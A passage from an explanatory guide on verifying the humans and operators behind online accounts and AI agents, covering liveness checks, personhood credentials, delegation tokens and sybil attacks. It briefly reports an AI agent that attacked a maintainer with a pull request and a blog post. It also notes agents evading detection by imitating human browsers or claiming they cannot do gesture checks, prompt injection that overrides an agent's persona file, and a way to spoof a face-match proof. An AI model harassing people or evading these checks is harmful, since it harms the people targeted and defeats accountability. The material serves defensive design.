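3. **Look for traces.** She checks the author's name and address, the message on each commit and the pull request description. A trailer naming Claude is a good reason to ask about AI use, but it doesn't show that an agent acted alone. A lack of traces doesn't clear the author either.
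4. **Apply the ordinary tests.** Does the change address an agreed problem? Has someone else already taken the issue? Do the tests pass? If the answer rules the change out, she closes it for that reason and doesn't mention AI.
5. **Ask once, neutrally.** If the change is worth her time, she could write: "Which date fails without this fix, and how did you test it? Did you use an AI tool or agent? Who will answer questions about the code?" The first question gives her something to check. She should put the same questions in the template so that nobody feels singled out.
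6. **Set a deadline.** A week is reasonable for a change that isn't urgent. If nobody replies, she closes the pull request because the author didn't respond and offers to reopen it.
7. **Decide under the rule that applies.** If the author discloses an agent and the project allows it, Ines reviews the change as usual. If the author denies using AI and no trace contradicts this, she accepts the answer and judges the code.

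The sixth and seventh steps leave some hard cases. An agent can answer all of Ines's questions convincingly, so a good reply doesn't prove a human wrote it. If the rules require a responsible person, she can ask that person to reply from their own account, though that reply is only as reliable as the account. In a project that bans AI for copyright reasons, she can decline a change because she isn't satisfied about its origin, without calling the author a liar. She should say what evidence would change her mind.

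Ines shouldn't spend an hour on the procedure for a trivial edit. Maintainers in Li and colleagues' surveys described spending time working out how contributors had used AI, even when the work was otherwise acceptable. For a typo, she can check the correction and merge or close it without asking anything, unless the project's rules require disclosure.

If Ines gets dozens of these pull requests, she can limit their number instead of investigating each author. GitHub lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once, and Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through software systems, sets such a limit for newcomers. Other projects require an existing member to vouch for newcomers first. A cap slows enthusiastic people as well as agents, but Ines can apply it without accusing anyone.

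## Checking that a human stands behind an account

Ines can ask who will answer for a pull request, but she has to take the reply on trust. A large platform can demand evidence, such as a selfie video or a passport. Depending on the method, the evidence may support one or more of four claims:

- Presence: a human is at the device now.
- Distinctness: the human is different from every other account holder.
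- Legal name: the platform, or a company it hires, knows who the human is.
- Authorship: the human wrote the post.

Platforms may call an account "verified" based on any of the first three, so readers can't learn much from a badge alone. Smith (2026), in *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*, reports that Meta uses selfies to counter scammers who rely on generative AI. The badge is free, but Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, argue that it gives users less than they should get. They want Ofcom, the British communications regulator, to set objective standards for how robust such schemes must be.

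### What each method shows

A passkey is a login key stored on a phone, a computer or a small hardware device. The user normally unlocks it with a touch, a face scan or a PIN, and the device sends the site a cryptographic signature. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit as saying that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". Marta could create a separate passkey for each of forty accounts.

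Apple's Face ID and Touch ID compare a face or fingerprint with one stored on the device, and an app receives only the result. A match is decent evidence that a person is present, but it doesn't show the platform whose face or fingerprint was used, or whether the same one has unlocked other accounts.

A selfie video can reveal more because the platform or its contractor receives the user's face. What the video shows depends on what they compare it with. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* describes comparing a video selfie with the photos on the user's own profile. That could help Marta recover a stolen account, but it doesn't show that she has only one. To show that from faces, Meta would have to compare hers with every other user's.

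Government ID is the usual way to establish a legal name. An ID doesn't show that its owner is present, so a platform may also ask for a selfie. *Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, warns that AI tools can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

World ID and personhood credentials aim to establish distinctness without a name.

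| Method | Presence | Distinctness | Legal name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Probably | No | No |
| Face ID or Touch ID | Yes, for someone enrolled on the device | No | No |
| Selfie video | Yes, unless the video is fake | Only if the platform compares all its users' faces | Only with an ID document |
| Government ID | Only with a live check | Partly, if the platform records which documents it has seen | Yes |
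| World ID | When the person enrols; later use shows control of the credential | Yes, if the person enrolled by iris scan | No |
| Personhood credential | When the person enrols; later use shows control of the credential | Yes, among one issuer's holders | No |

The table has no column for authorship because none of these methods provides evidence of who wrote a comment. Marta can unlock her phone with her own face and then paste in a comment that Pip wrote.

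### X's liveness checks

X introduced its liveness checks in October 2026. "Unusual or automated-looking activity" triggers a check, according to X's announcement, quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). That could include both an agent that posts all night and a person who likes fifty posts in a minute.

To pass X's liveness check, a user submits a selfie video or uses Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera, which would be less intrusive. X receives an image of the user's face from a selfie video, but only the phone's confirmation of a match from a fingerprint check. X has a separate arrangement with Au10tix, an ID-checking company, for access to certain features.

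It is less clear what happens to an account that fails the check. Hutchinson's report doesn't mention a penalty, but X can already hide an account's posts from search or suspend the account under its automation rules, so Marta should treat a request to verify as urgent.

X has a reputation for handling mistakes poorly. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes a wave of suspensions for "inauthentic behaviors" in March, before the checks existed. Many suspended users said they had only liked or reposted things, and one reported that an account with 249,000 followers had been locked for over four months. X often rejected appeals almost instantly. These reports come from the users themselves, so they can't show how common wrongful suspensions are. A liveness check might help such users, because they could respond with evidence instead of an appeal.

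Pip's account could easily trigger a check even with its "Automated" label on, because its activity is automated. If X is asking whether a human manages the account, Marta can pass honestly, but she has to do it herself because submitting a face generated by Pip would be fraud. If the request arrives overnight, Pip may be unable to continue until morning, so she should set it to stop and alert her when it meets an unexpected prompt.

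### Reddit's selective verification

Reddit announced human verification in March 2026 together with its [App] label. It asks accounts to verify only if they show signs of automation, such as posting unusually fast, and Huffman expects such requests to be rare. Accounts that don't pass may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID and was considering World ID. It regards government ID as a last resort for places where the law requires it.

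Reddit promises to check only that a human runs an account, not who they are, according to Biometric Update. Age-verification laws make this promise harder to keep. In the UK, users who want to see restricted content must send a selfie or government ID to the company Persona. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, reports that Persona keeps the images for at most seven days and doesn't pass them to Reddit, which stores only the user's verification status and birthdate. Reddit still doesn't learn the user's name, but a user who sends a passport has to trust Persona with it.

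In an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, Huffman also said he wanted to know whether a human was using Reddit "right now – regardless of the tooling you're using". He isn't checking who wrote the text, and Reddit allows people to post AI-written text unless a community's moderators forbid it. Someone who copies Pip's comments into Reddit all day could therefore pass the check truthfully.

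If Reddit asks for proof that a human is behind Pip's own account, Marta should register the account as an app rather than use her fingerprint to pass the check as an ordinary user. Otherwise the account would be unlabelled, and readers would take it for a person's.

### How a personhood credential works

A forum that wants to give each person one vote must check that no one votes from two accounts, which neither a passkey nor Face ID can do. It could ask everyone for a passport, but then it would know all its members' names. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials to avoid this. The issuer, which could be a government, a company or a non-profit, certifies that it believes the holder is a real person who hasn't had a credential from it before.

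Suppose Marta wants to join such a forum:

1. She enrols with an issuer. It might check her passport, compare her iris with those of earlier applicants, or rely on people it already trusts to vouch for her. Some of the evidence must originate offline, so that an agent can't enrol by itself.
2. Her phone creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The issuer adds her public key to its list of valid ones. It can record that somebody has used her passport number to enrol without recording which key is hers.
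3. When she joins the forum, her phone proves that she has a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum doesn't find out which key is hers.
4. Her phone also calculates a number called a nullifier, *n* = *f*(*s*, *d*), where *s* is her secret and *d* identifies the forum. The proof covers this calculation, so she can't make up a number. If she tries to open a second account, the forum sees the same *n* again. It can't work backwards from *n* to *s*.
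5. The credential eventually expires, or the issuer checks from time to time that the original holder still controls it.

The nullifier acts as Marta's pseudonym on that forum. On another site *d* is different, so *n* is different too, and the two sites can't match their records by comparing nullifiers. Each site can set its own limit on accounts per person, such as one or three, and can refuse a nullifier it has banned.

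| | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | That Marta enrolled, and whatever evidence she gave | Where she uses the credential, or whether she uses it at all |
| Forum | That she has a valid credential, and whether it already has an account there | Her name, which credential is hers, and her accounts elsewhere |

This separation should survive even if the issuer and the forum pool their records. But it protects only the credential, and Marta could still give herself away through her browser, her email address or a habit of posting the same joke on both sites.

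Privacy also makes lost credentials harder to deal with. If Marta's phone is stolen and the issuer has kept no link between her and her key, it can't easily tell which credential to cancel. A short expiry period limits how long the thief can use the credential, but Marta would have to renew it more often.

The guarantee of distinctness applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single institution can decide who counts as a person online. A forum that accepted five issuers could end up with five accounts from Marta, which is still far fewer than she could open with email addresses.

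### What exists so far

World ID is the best-known system of this type. Its lead developer, Tools for Humanity, built a device called the Orb that scans people's irises so the system can check whether they have enrolled before. The project, then called Worldcoin, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Among its rivals, Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena several thousand.

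Adler and colleagues did not assess whether any of these systems meets their requirements. Some of them worked at OpenAI, and they disclose that Sam Altman, who runs it, co-founded Tools for Humanity. They state that they don't endorse World ID. World ID now also offers checks that don't use the Orb, so a platform that needs distinctness should find out which check a user has passed.

Some governments have based credentials on documents people already have. British Columbia was issuing a "Person Credential" by 2024, and developers had built prototypes that turn passports into privacy-preserving credentials.

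The big platforms have so far favoured lighter checks, which would not show a forum how many accounts Marta has. X's October system tests for presence, and Reddit began verifying accounts with passkeys while it was still only considering World ID. Google has been testing a version of reCAPTCHA, its tool for blocking bots, that analyses video of a user's hand making gestures. *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (McNeal, 2026) describes how it extracts the positions of points on the hand to decide whether the user is real.

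### Handing a verified account to an agent

Marta can pass a liveness check herself and then let Pip use the account. A better deepfake detector wouldn't help, because she faked nothing.

Personhood credentials have the same limitation. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile and then has an agent use it to deceive people. They reply that one such profile does less harm than hundreds. This is a good answer to concerns about mass manipulation, but it does little to help the person the agent is talking to.

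A platform that bans handovers has to look for them after the check. For example, it could watch for accounts that are active at all hours, but Marta can tell Pip to be active only during working hours. And if the platform could reliably recognise an agent from its behaviour, it would need the check much less.

Repeating the check works better against stolen or sold accounts. FACEIT, a gaming platform, scans the user's face again when a verified account behaves suspiciously. According to its *Verification Selfie Recheck Guide*, the new scan must match the original, and a flagged player can't join a matchmaking queue until they complete it. Someone who has bought the account will struggle to match the seller's face, but Marta can pass the scan whenever FACEIT asks for one. Even a scan before every post would prove only that she was there, and few human users would put up with it.

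Handing a credential to an agent can also be legitimate. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could use its operator's personhood credential to show that a real person is behind it, without naming that person. If the operator ignored harm the agent caused, the platform could suspend the credential. Someone harmed by the agent would still not know whom to sue, which is one reason to consider credentials that do name the person.

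### Rented identities

Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" to appear if one credential can open unlimited accounts. Workers would verify many accounts and pass them to bots.

Limiting the number of accounts per credential means a farm needs many more people. It also gives those people something to lose, because a forum that bans a rented account can later refuse the person who rented it out. But the privacy design weakens this deterrent. Since sites can't link a person's pseudonyms, a ban on one forum doesn't apply on others. Someone who never intended to use a forum loses almost nothing by renting out their place on it.

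Expiry dates and repeat checks force a renter to keep going back to the original owner. They are most useful against one-off sales and thefts, and less useful when the owner cooperates for a monthly payment.

### Errors and exclusion

A liveness check can accept a fake or reject a real person. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) reports that iProov, which sells face verification, had a false rejection rate of 0.14% in laboratory tests for a 2024 certification. At that rate, checks on 10 million real people would wrongly reject about 14,000. This rate doesn't measure how many fakes get through, and lighting and cameras at home may be worse than in a laboratory.

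An average failure rate can also hide much higher rates for some groups. The iProov certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences, such as burn survivors and people with craniofacial conditions. In a survey of adults with facial differences by the campaign group Face Equality International, 58% of respondents who had tried airport passport gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. Passport gates use a different technology, so the survey doesn't give a failure rate for selfie checks. But it is a good reason to test selfie checks on people with facial differences before making the checks compulsory.

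Che notes that some people fail before matching starts, because the camera rejects their face or the software requires a movement they can't make. In 2025 India's Supreme Court ordered alternatives to checks that require blinking. A platform's retry rules can make these problems worse. Under Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services*, someone who fails its selfie check twice must wait 30 days to try again.

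Alternative checks for people who can't complete the standard one may also help agents get through. If someone can't do the hand gestures in Google's reCAPTCHA, it goes back to visual and audio puzzles, which AI systems can often solve. An agent could get these puzzles by claiming that it can't do the gestures. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, offers in-person identity checks, which are much harder for software to exploit but require people to travel.

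Other people lack the required document or device. Around 850 million people have no official ID, according to the figure Adler and colleagues cite, so credentials based only on passports and identity cards would exclude them. McNeal reports that another recent change to reCAPTCHA requires Android phones to have Google's software, which causes problems for people who have deliberately removed it. Adler and colleagues recommend keeping basic services open to people without credentials and reserving verification for extra features. For example, a forum could let anyone read and post but count only votes from verified users.

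### Privacy and the pressure to verify

Someone whose facial data leaks can't change their face the way they could change a password. Meta tries to reduce this risk by deleting the numerical description of a user's face as soon as it finishes the comparison. Users can't easily confirm that a company has done this, so they have to rely on its word or on outside audits. Several governments restricted Worldcoin over how it collected data, though some later lifted their restrictions.

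Even a well-designed credential can discourage people from speaking. Someone who criticises their government may not trust a mathematical guarantee that they can't check, particularly if the same government issued the credential. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents. And if readers start to take unverified accounts less seriously, voluntary verification may become hard to avoid.

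Adler and colleagues respond that doing nothing also threatens privacy. If agents overwhelm a site, it may start demanding passports from everyone, which would reveal much more than a personhood credential. This argument is persuasive for a platform that already asks for ID or is about to, but weaker for a small forum that has never asked for any and whose moderators can still keep up with the spam.

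## Linking an agent to a responsible person with digital credentials

Checking Marta's passport confirms who she is, but it doesn't show which posts on her account came from Pip or whether she authorised them. Researchers have proposed giving each agent an identifier and having operators sign statements of what their agents may do. A platform could then treat an agent openly as an agent and still have a person to turn to when something goes wrong.

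### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID made up of an identifier, which picks out one running AI system, and attributes, which give other people useful information about it. The paper suggests starting with a technical description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started it or that it started. An aircraft's tail number works similarly, since people can use it to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

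The ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one. Chan and colleagues would keep the old ID when a user reloads a saved session, because earlier incidents may help explain what the system does next. By the same reasoning, Pip should keep its ID when it restarts with its old notes.

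Someone could alter an agent's ID in transit, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents tampering in transit, and digital signatures can expose forgeries. A genuine ID on the wrong agent is harder to detect, because that requires a link between the ID and what the agent sends.

It is also unclear who would issue Pip's ID. The proposal relies mainly on the companies that run AI systems for users, but Marta runs Pip herself. Chan and colleagues leave this problem for later work but suggest a possible model in Let's Encrypt, a service that automated issuing the certificates websites use for secure connections.

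### How an operator signs for an agent

Marta needs a digital signature to show that she authorised something, because an identifier alone doesn't show this. Like a personhood credential, a digital signature relies on a secret private key and a matching public key that she can give to anyone. Her computer uses the private key to calculate a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't use that key to sign anything else in her name. Changing even one character of the message makes the check fail.

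A platform can also test whether Pip holds a particular private key by sending it a random message to sign. A correct signature shows that whoever replied has the key, but not who they are or what software they are running.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use signatures to connect three digital documents, which they call tokens:

- The user's ID token is a signed statement about Marta from an identity provider, such as Google.
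- The agent-ID token identifies Pip and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which Marta signs herself, refers to the other two and authorises Pip to act for her. It sets out what Pip may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether she has cancelled it.

The delegation token is a signed credential stating that a particular person authorised a particular agent to act within specified limits. The design extends OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, which many sites already use to let people log in through another company or give an app access to their calendar.

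South and colleagues want the limits in a form that ordinary software can enforce, such as a list of the files an agent may change. A language model could translate Marta's plain-English instructions into rules of this kind, and she would check the result. Such rules protect against prompt injection better than an instruction in Pip's persona file. A malicious web page might persuade Pip to ignore the instruction, but the platform's software would still block any action the credential doesn't permit.

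### An example from passport to revocation

Suppose an invented code-hosting site accepts delegation credentials. Marta could use one as follows:

1. **She proves who she is.** Marta shows her passport to an issuer that the site trusts. The issuer records her name and signs an ID token that contains her public key and the code "person 4821" instead of her name.
2. **She registers Pip.** Pip's software creates its own pair of keys on her laptop. The issuer signs an agent-ID token containing Pip's public key.
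3. **She signs the delegation credential.** It allows the holder of Pip's key to propose changes to documentation and reply to comments on them from 1 to 31 December. It doesn't allow Pip to create repositories or authorise other agents.
4. **Pip signs a request.** To propose a spelling correction, Pip sends the tokens with a fresh signature. The signature covers the action, the web address, the time and a random number that Pip uses only once, so an eavesdropper can't send the same request again.
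5. **The site checks the chain.** It checks the issuer's signature on the ID tokens, Marta's on the delegation credential and Pip's on the request. It then checks the limits.
6. **The site shows a label.** Readers see "AI agent acting for a verified person" and a button for reporting problems.
7. **The site or Marta revokes access.** If Pip starts insulting maintainers, the site can suspend it immediately. Marta can also cancel the credential through the issuer, so that other sites refuse it too.

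For an action *a* at time *t*, the site's rule is:

accept if all signatures are valid, *a* ∈ *S*, *t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂, and the credential is not on the cancellation list

Here *S* is the set of permitted actions, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the times when the permission starts and ends. If Pip tried to create a repository for a blog attacking a maintainer, the site would refuse because creating repositories isn't in *S*, even though every signature was valid. But the site would accept an insulting reply under a pull request, because replying is in *S* and the rule doesn't restrict what Pip writes.

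Cancellation also takes time to reach other sites. If a site checks the issuer's list every ten minutes, it could accept Pip's requests for up to ten minutes after Marta cancels. In a financial trading example, Ramil and colleagues make large trades wait about 13 minutes, which is longer than the 4 minutes or so a cancellation takes to become final. A code-hosting site could also delay risky actions, such as deleting a project. Cancellation doesn't stop the process on Marta's laptop, so she has to stop it herself.

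### Who learns the operator's name

In this example, Marta is anonymous to readers and to the site, but not to the issuer:

| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Marta's name, that she runs Pip, and possibly which sites Pip uses | What Pip writes, unless it looks |
| Site | The code "person 4821", Pip's permissions and Pip's activity there | Marta's name |
| Readers | That Pip is an agent and a verified person authorised it | Marta's name and, unless the site shows it, her code |
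| Court or authority with the necessary legal power | The code from the site, then the name from the issuer | Anything the site or issuer has deleted |

If Pip defames a maintainer, the maintainer could ask a court to order the site to disclose the code and to order the issuer to match the code to a name. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that it may be appropriate for only government authorities to see a user's identity. This arrangement works only if the issuer keeps a record of which name goes with which code and answers lawful requests, whereas a personhood credential can hide that match even from its issuer.

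The issuer therefore becomes a privacy risk. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider that handles every login can track an agent across sites and profile its activity. Giving Marta a different code on each site, and giving her and Pip different keys on each site, would stop the sites from matching codes or keys but would hide nothing from the issuer.

With verifiable credentials, a standard for signed statements that people store and present themselves, Marta could show a site only the facts it needs, without going through the issuer each time. But South and colleagues note that OpenID Connect already has well-tested tools for renewing and cancelling permissions, which a system based on verifiable credentials would have to replicate.

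### What others have built

Credentials linking agents to responsible people are more developed for shopping than for public posting. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of a particular purchase. Visa has a protocol for identifying agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for agents' checkouts. Limits are easier to write for purchases, which have a price and a seller, than for posts, where a limit might be that the agent must not humiliate anyone.

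Companies are also adapting their internal login systems. Otsuka and colleagues describe "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name the user and the agent in separate fields so that a service can tell them apart. They also describe a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft ties agents to their owners and has an agent sign each request, as Pip does in the example. When they reviewed it in April 2026, its section on security considerations was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

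*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents send websites a delegation token in a standard part of each web request. The token would link the agent to a user's existing account without exposing the user's identity. However, anyone who copies this "bearer" token can use it, so it protects Marta less well than a fresh signature on every request.

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes linked identifiers that would create a tamper-evident record of everything an agent does. It is one person's draft, not an IETF standard, and was due to expire on 3 December 2026. AI Frontiers describes efforts to build infrastructure for agents, including IDs and registration, as early-stage, and that description is fair for agents that post in public.

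### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is the most developed method for identifying agents to ordinary websites. The agent signs part of each web request, and the site checks the signature against a public key that the agent's provider has published. Bots have long been able to state a name in their requests, but anyone can copy a name. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that bot-detection companies have begun implementing Web Bot Auth. On 28 August 2025, according to the references of *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, published a post on recognising agents by their signatures.

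*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six explicitly made their traffic look like it came from a person using Chrome on a home or local connection. The index counted products, so it doesn't show what share of agent traffic was signed, and more products may have adopted signing since. The signing standard was still at an early stage in September 2026, when *terms.txt* (2026) cited the first version of an IETF working group's draft.

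A website can use a signature from ChatGPT Agent to verify that a request came from OpenAI's product. The signature doesn't identify the user who gave the agent its task, though OpenAI may know who it was. Pip has no such company behind it. Marta could publish a key for Pip herself, but a site with no record of her could use it only to confirm that the same keyholder was back. This would still help a maintainer check whether Pip had the same key as last month. To connect the key to Marta, the site would also need something like a delegation credential.

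### Binding Agent ID

A key can't show which program is using it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, therefore tie an agent's identity to its program, its configuration and its owner's face. Their agent identifier combines:

- a hash of the program (a short code that changes if anyone alters the program),
- a hash of the configuration, which includes the agent's behavioural rules and a numerical description of the owner's face,
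- the owner's user ID, and
- a readable name.

The owner passes an identity check and proves they passed without revealing their name. They then register the agent on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party can secretly rewrite. The blockchain also lists each owner's agents. If Marta registered forty agents, anyone could see that they had the same owner, even without knowing her name.

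To prove its identity, the agent uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This software runs a program and produces a proof that this exact program gave this result, without revealing the private data that went into it. The agent proves three things:

1. The operator's face matches the stored one. The software turns a camera image into a list of 128 numbers, **v**, and compares it with the stored list, **w**. The match succeeds if (**v** · **w**) / (‖**v**‖ ‖**w**‖) ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold for how similar the lists must be.
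2. The agent's configuration has the same hash as the one on the blockchain.
3. The registered program carried out each turn of the task correctly. Each turn's proof includes a check of the previous proof, so nobody can drop or reorder turns. The proof also shows which web server sent the model's response.

Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Step | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
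|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 15.0 seconds | 14 milliseconds | 238 KB |
| Configuration | 31.4 seconds | 28 milliseconds | 488 KB |
| First turn | 40.1 seconds | 43 milliseconds | 737 KB |
| Second turn | 37.7 seconds | 74 milliseconds | 987 KB |
| Third turn | 38.3 seconds | 93 milliseconds | 1,236 KB |

Checking the proofs is fast enough for a busy website, but creating them is slow. At the measured speed, creating them would add more than an hour to a 100-turn task for Pip. The proofs also grew by about 250 KB per step, although the paper's theoretical analysis gives a constant size of 150–250 KB. If that growth continued, the proof for 100 turns would be around 25 MB.

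Registering a user took 390,325 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, while registering an agent took 507,763 and updating one took 128,837. At an illustrative price of 10 billionths of an ether per unit, registering the user and the agent would cost about 0.009 ether extra.

The face match has a more serious weakness. The proof shows that two lists of numbers are similar, but not that one of them came from an image a camera has just taken. Someone who stole Pip's configuration file could apparently submit the stored list in place of one from a new image and get a perfect match. The published protocol describes no safeguard against this.

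### Five changes that a credential might miss

Suppose readers have come to trust Pip, and then something behind the account changes. The proposals differ in what they would catch.

Signing each request protects against a stolen token, but a thief who copies Pip's private key can send requests that pass every check in the delegation example. The expiry date limits how long the thief can use the key, and Marta can cancel the credential once she notices. Until then the record points to her, which is why Chan and colleagues don't want an ID to be the only evidence in an investigation. Binding Agent ID would stop a thief who had only the key from running a different program as Pip, but it would probably not stop one who had copied the whole agent, including the configuration file. Keeping the key in a chip it can't be copied from would help more, because the thief would then need access to Marta's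 computer.

The signatures remain valid when the agent's model changes. Chan and colleagues would require a new system identifier in that case, but somebody has to report the change. Binding Agent ID would detect Marta switching models if the registered configuration includes the choice of model. It wouldn't detect a provider putting a different model behind the same web address without saying so, because the proof identifies the server and not the model running on it.

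Ramil and colleagues register a hash of the model, but nobody can recheck it during use without access to the model, so they look for changes in the agent's behaviour instead. In their example, an agent's response time averages 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and an alarm goes off if it moves by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A slow network could cause a false alarm, and a malicious model that responded at the usual speed would go undetected unless the platform monitored something else that gave it away.

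A delegation credential also can't detect an edit to the persona file, because Pip's key and permissions stay the same. Binding Agent ID can catch the edit if the registered configuration includes `SOUL.md`. Pip would then fail the check after every edit, even a harmless one, until Marta paid to update the blockchain. Registering the memory files the same way would be impractical because they change so often. A successful check shows only that the file is unchanged, not that the persona is good.

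If Marta sells the account and hands over Pip's keys, the buyer can carry on as Pip until the credential expires and needs a new signature from her. Binding Agent ID's face match makes a sale more awkward, but Marta could still show her face or give the buyer the stored numbers. The best deterrent is that her name stays on the issuer's record. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that lending an ID puts the lender's reputation at risk. An honest buyer would get a new credential, and the site would see that "person 4821" was no longer responsible for Pip. The site should also tell readers, who may be relying on the previous owner's record.

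Chan and colleagues' IDs are most useful when an agent starts other agents. In their example, an agent starts several others to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The links can be missing if the user runs the callers without IDs or copies instructions into new sessions by hand.

With delegation credentials, each new agent should have its own key and no more permission than its parent. If Pip may edit ten projects until 31 December, it could authorise a helper to edit two of them until 10 December, but not to edit an eleventh. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service trace a chain of delegations back to the original person. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions, so they can't reliably check whether a helper has more permission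 than its parent. In the worked example, the site would refuse a helper with its own key because Marta didn't allow Pip to authorise anyone. If Pip shared its key with the helper, the site couldn't distinguish the two agents.

| Change | Chan and colleagues' ID | Delegation credential | Binding Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied key | Not by itself | No, but expiry and cancellation limit the harm | Yes, if the thief runs a different program; probably not if they copy everything |
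| Swapped model | Only if somebody updates the ID | No | Only if it changes the configuration or server |
| Edited persona file | Only if the ID covers the file | No | Yes, if the registered configuration includes the file |
| Sold account | No | Not until it needs a new signature | Possibly, unless the seller cooperates |
| Agent starts others | Yes, if the IDs link them | Yes, if each has its own key | Only if the owner registers them |

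### Will the operators who cause trouble enrol?

Someone who wants to run a spam agent has little reason to prove their identity first. *FP-Agent* points out that voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth don't work on agents that don't identify themselves. A credential could therefore help platforms identify Marta but not the person behind crabby-rathbun.

Chan and colleagues reply that platforms can make credentials worth having. An agent without one could still use the service, but with lower usage limits. These could be loose enough that people would rarely notice them but tight enough to restrain an agent sending thousands of messages. A platform could also ask any visitor who failed a CAPTCHA for an ID.

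Delegation credentials work best where the platform controls how software connects. A site can refuse to issue an API token to an agent that lacks a credential, and it doesn't have to guess whether the applicant is human. An agent that uses an ordinary browser can avoid that rule by passing as a person.

Many agents can still be detected from the technical information they send with their web requests. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) studied six web agents and found that all of them varied the order of this information in a way that real browsers don't. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use also broke a rule that normal browsers follow. Skyvern otherwise looked much like a human's browser, though, and the study concludes that agents are getting better at imitation. A platform that relies on this information to detect agents will probably have to keep updating its methods.

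A platform could limit every account that has neither an agent credential nor proof that its user is human. It would then not need to detect agents, but it would also restrict people who can't or won't verify themselves. The limits are therefore easier to justify for bulk messages or votes than for a single comment or pull request.

Limits on volume would also have done little to protect Shambaugh. The agent that attacked him needed only one pull request and one blog post, which any reasonable limit would allow. To prevent a repeat, a project would have to require a credential before an agent's first contribution, and it would still need to recognise agents that arrived without one.

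A strict credential requirement could also shut out honest operators. Chan and colleagues worry that people who run their own agents might lose access to services or have to switch to a company's product. Before a platform restricts agents without credentials, it should make sure that people who run agents on their own laptops can get credentials cheaply and from more than one issuer.

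## Limiting how many accounts one operator can run

Labels and credentials help readers judge individual accounts, but they don't stop one operator from using forty accounts to inflate votes, stars and follower counts. Computer scientists call this a sybil attack and were studying it long before agents could open accounts. Their main theoretical result suggests that platforms will have difficulty counting people without checking who they are.

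### Douceur's proof

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do calculations for each other. Such a network might keep copies of a file on three machines so that one hostile machine can't destroy it, but this fails if one attacker controls all three. Douceur proved that one party can always present several identities unless a trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party, or very unrealistic conditions hold.

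His model is kind to the defender. Every message arrives, and nobody can break the encryption. But members know each other only through messages, so a newcomer has just two ways to show that it is a separate party. It can do something that one party couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing, or existing members can vouch for it. The proof shows in four steps how both can fail:

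1. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member. An attacker with *ρ* times that member's computing power can solve *ρ* puzzles in the same time, and so present *ρ* identities.
2. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can solve one puzzle, then use the same computer for the next. There is then no limit on the number of identities.
3. Suppose the network accepts anyone for whom *q* members vouch. An attacker with enough computing power to get *q* identities past the puzzles can have them vouch for as many more as it likes.
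4. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one weak computer can win over *q* members under one name and then another *q* under a second name. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it can present 20 identities.

A platform could avoid all four problems only if its members had nearly identical resources, everyone tested all the newcomers simultaneously, and each newcomer needed more members to vouch for them than there were attackers. No public platform comes close to meeting these conditions. People sign up at all hours, and an operator with a rented server has far more computing power than someone with an old phone.

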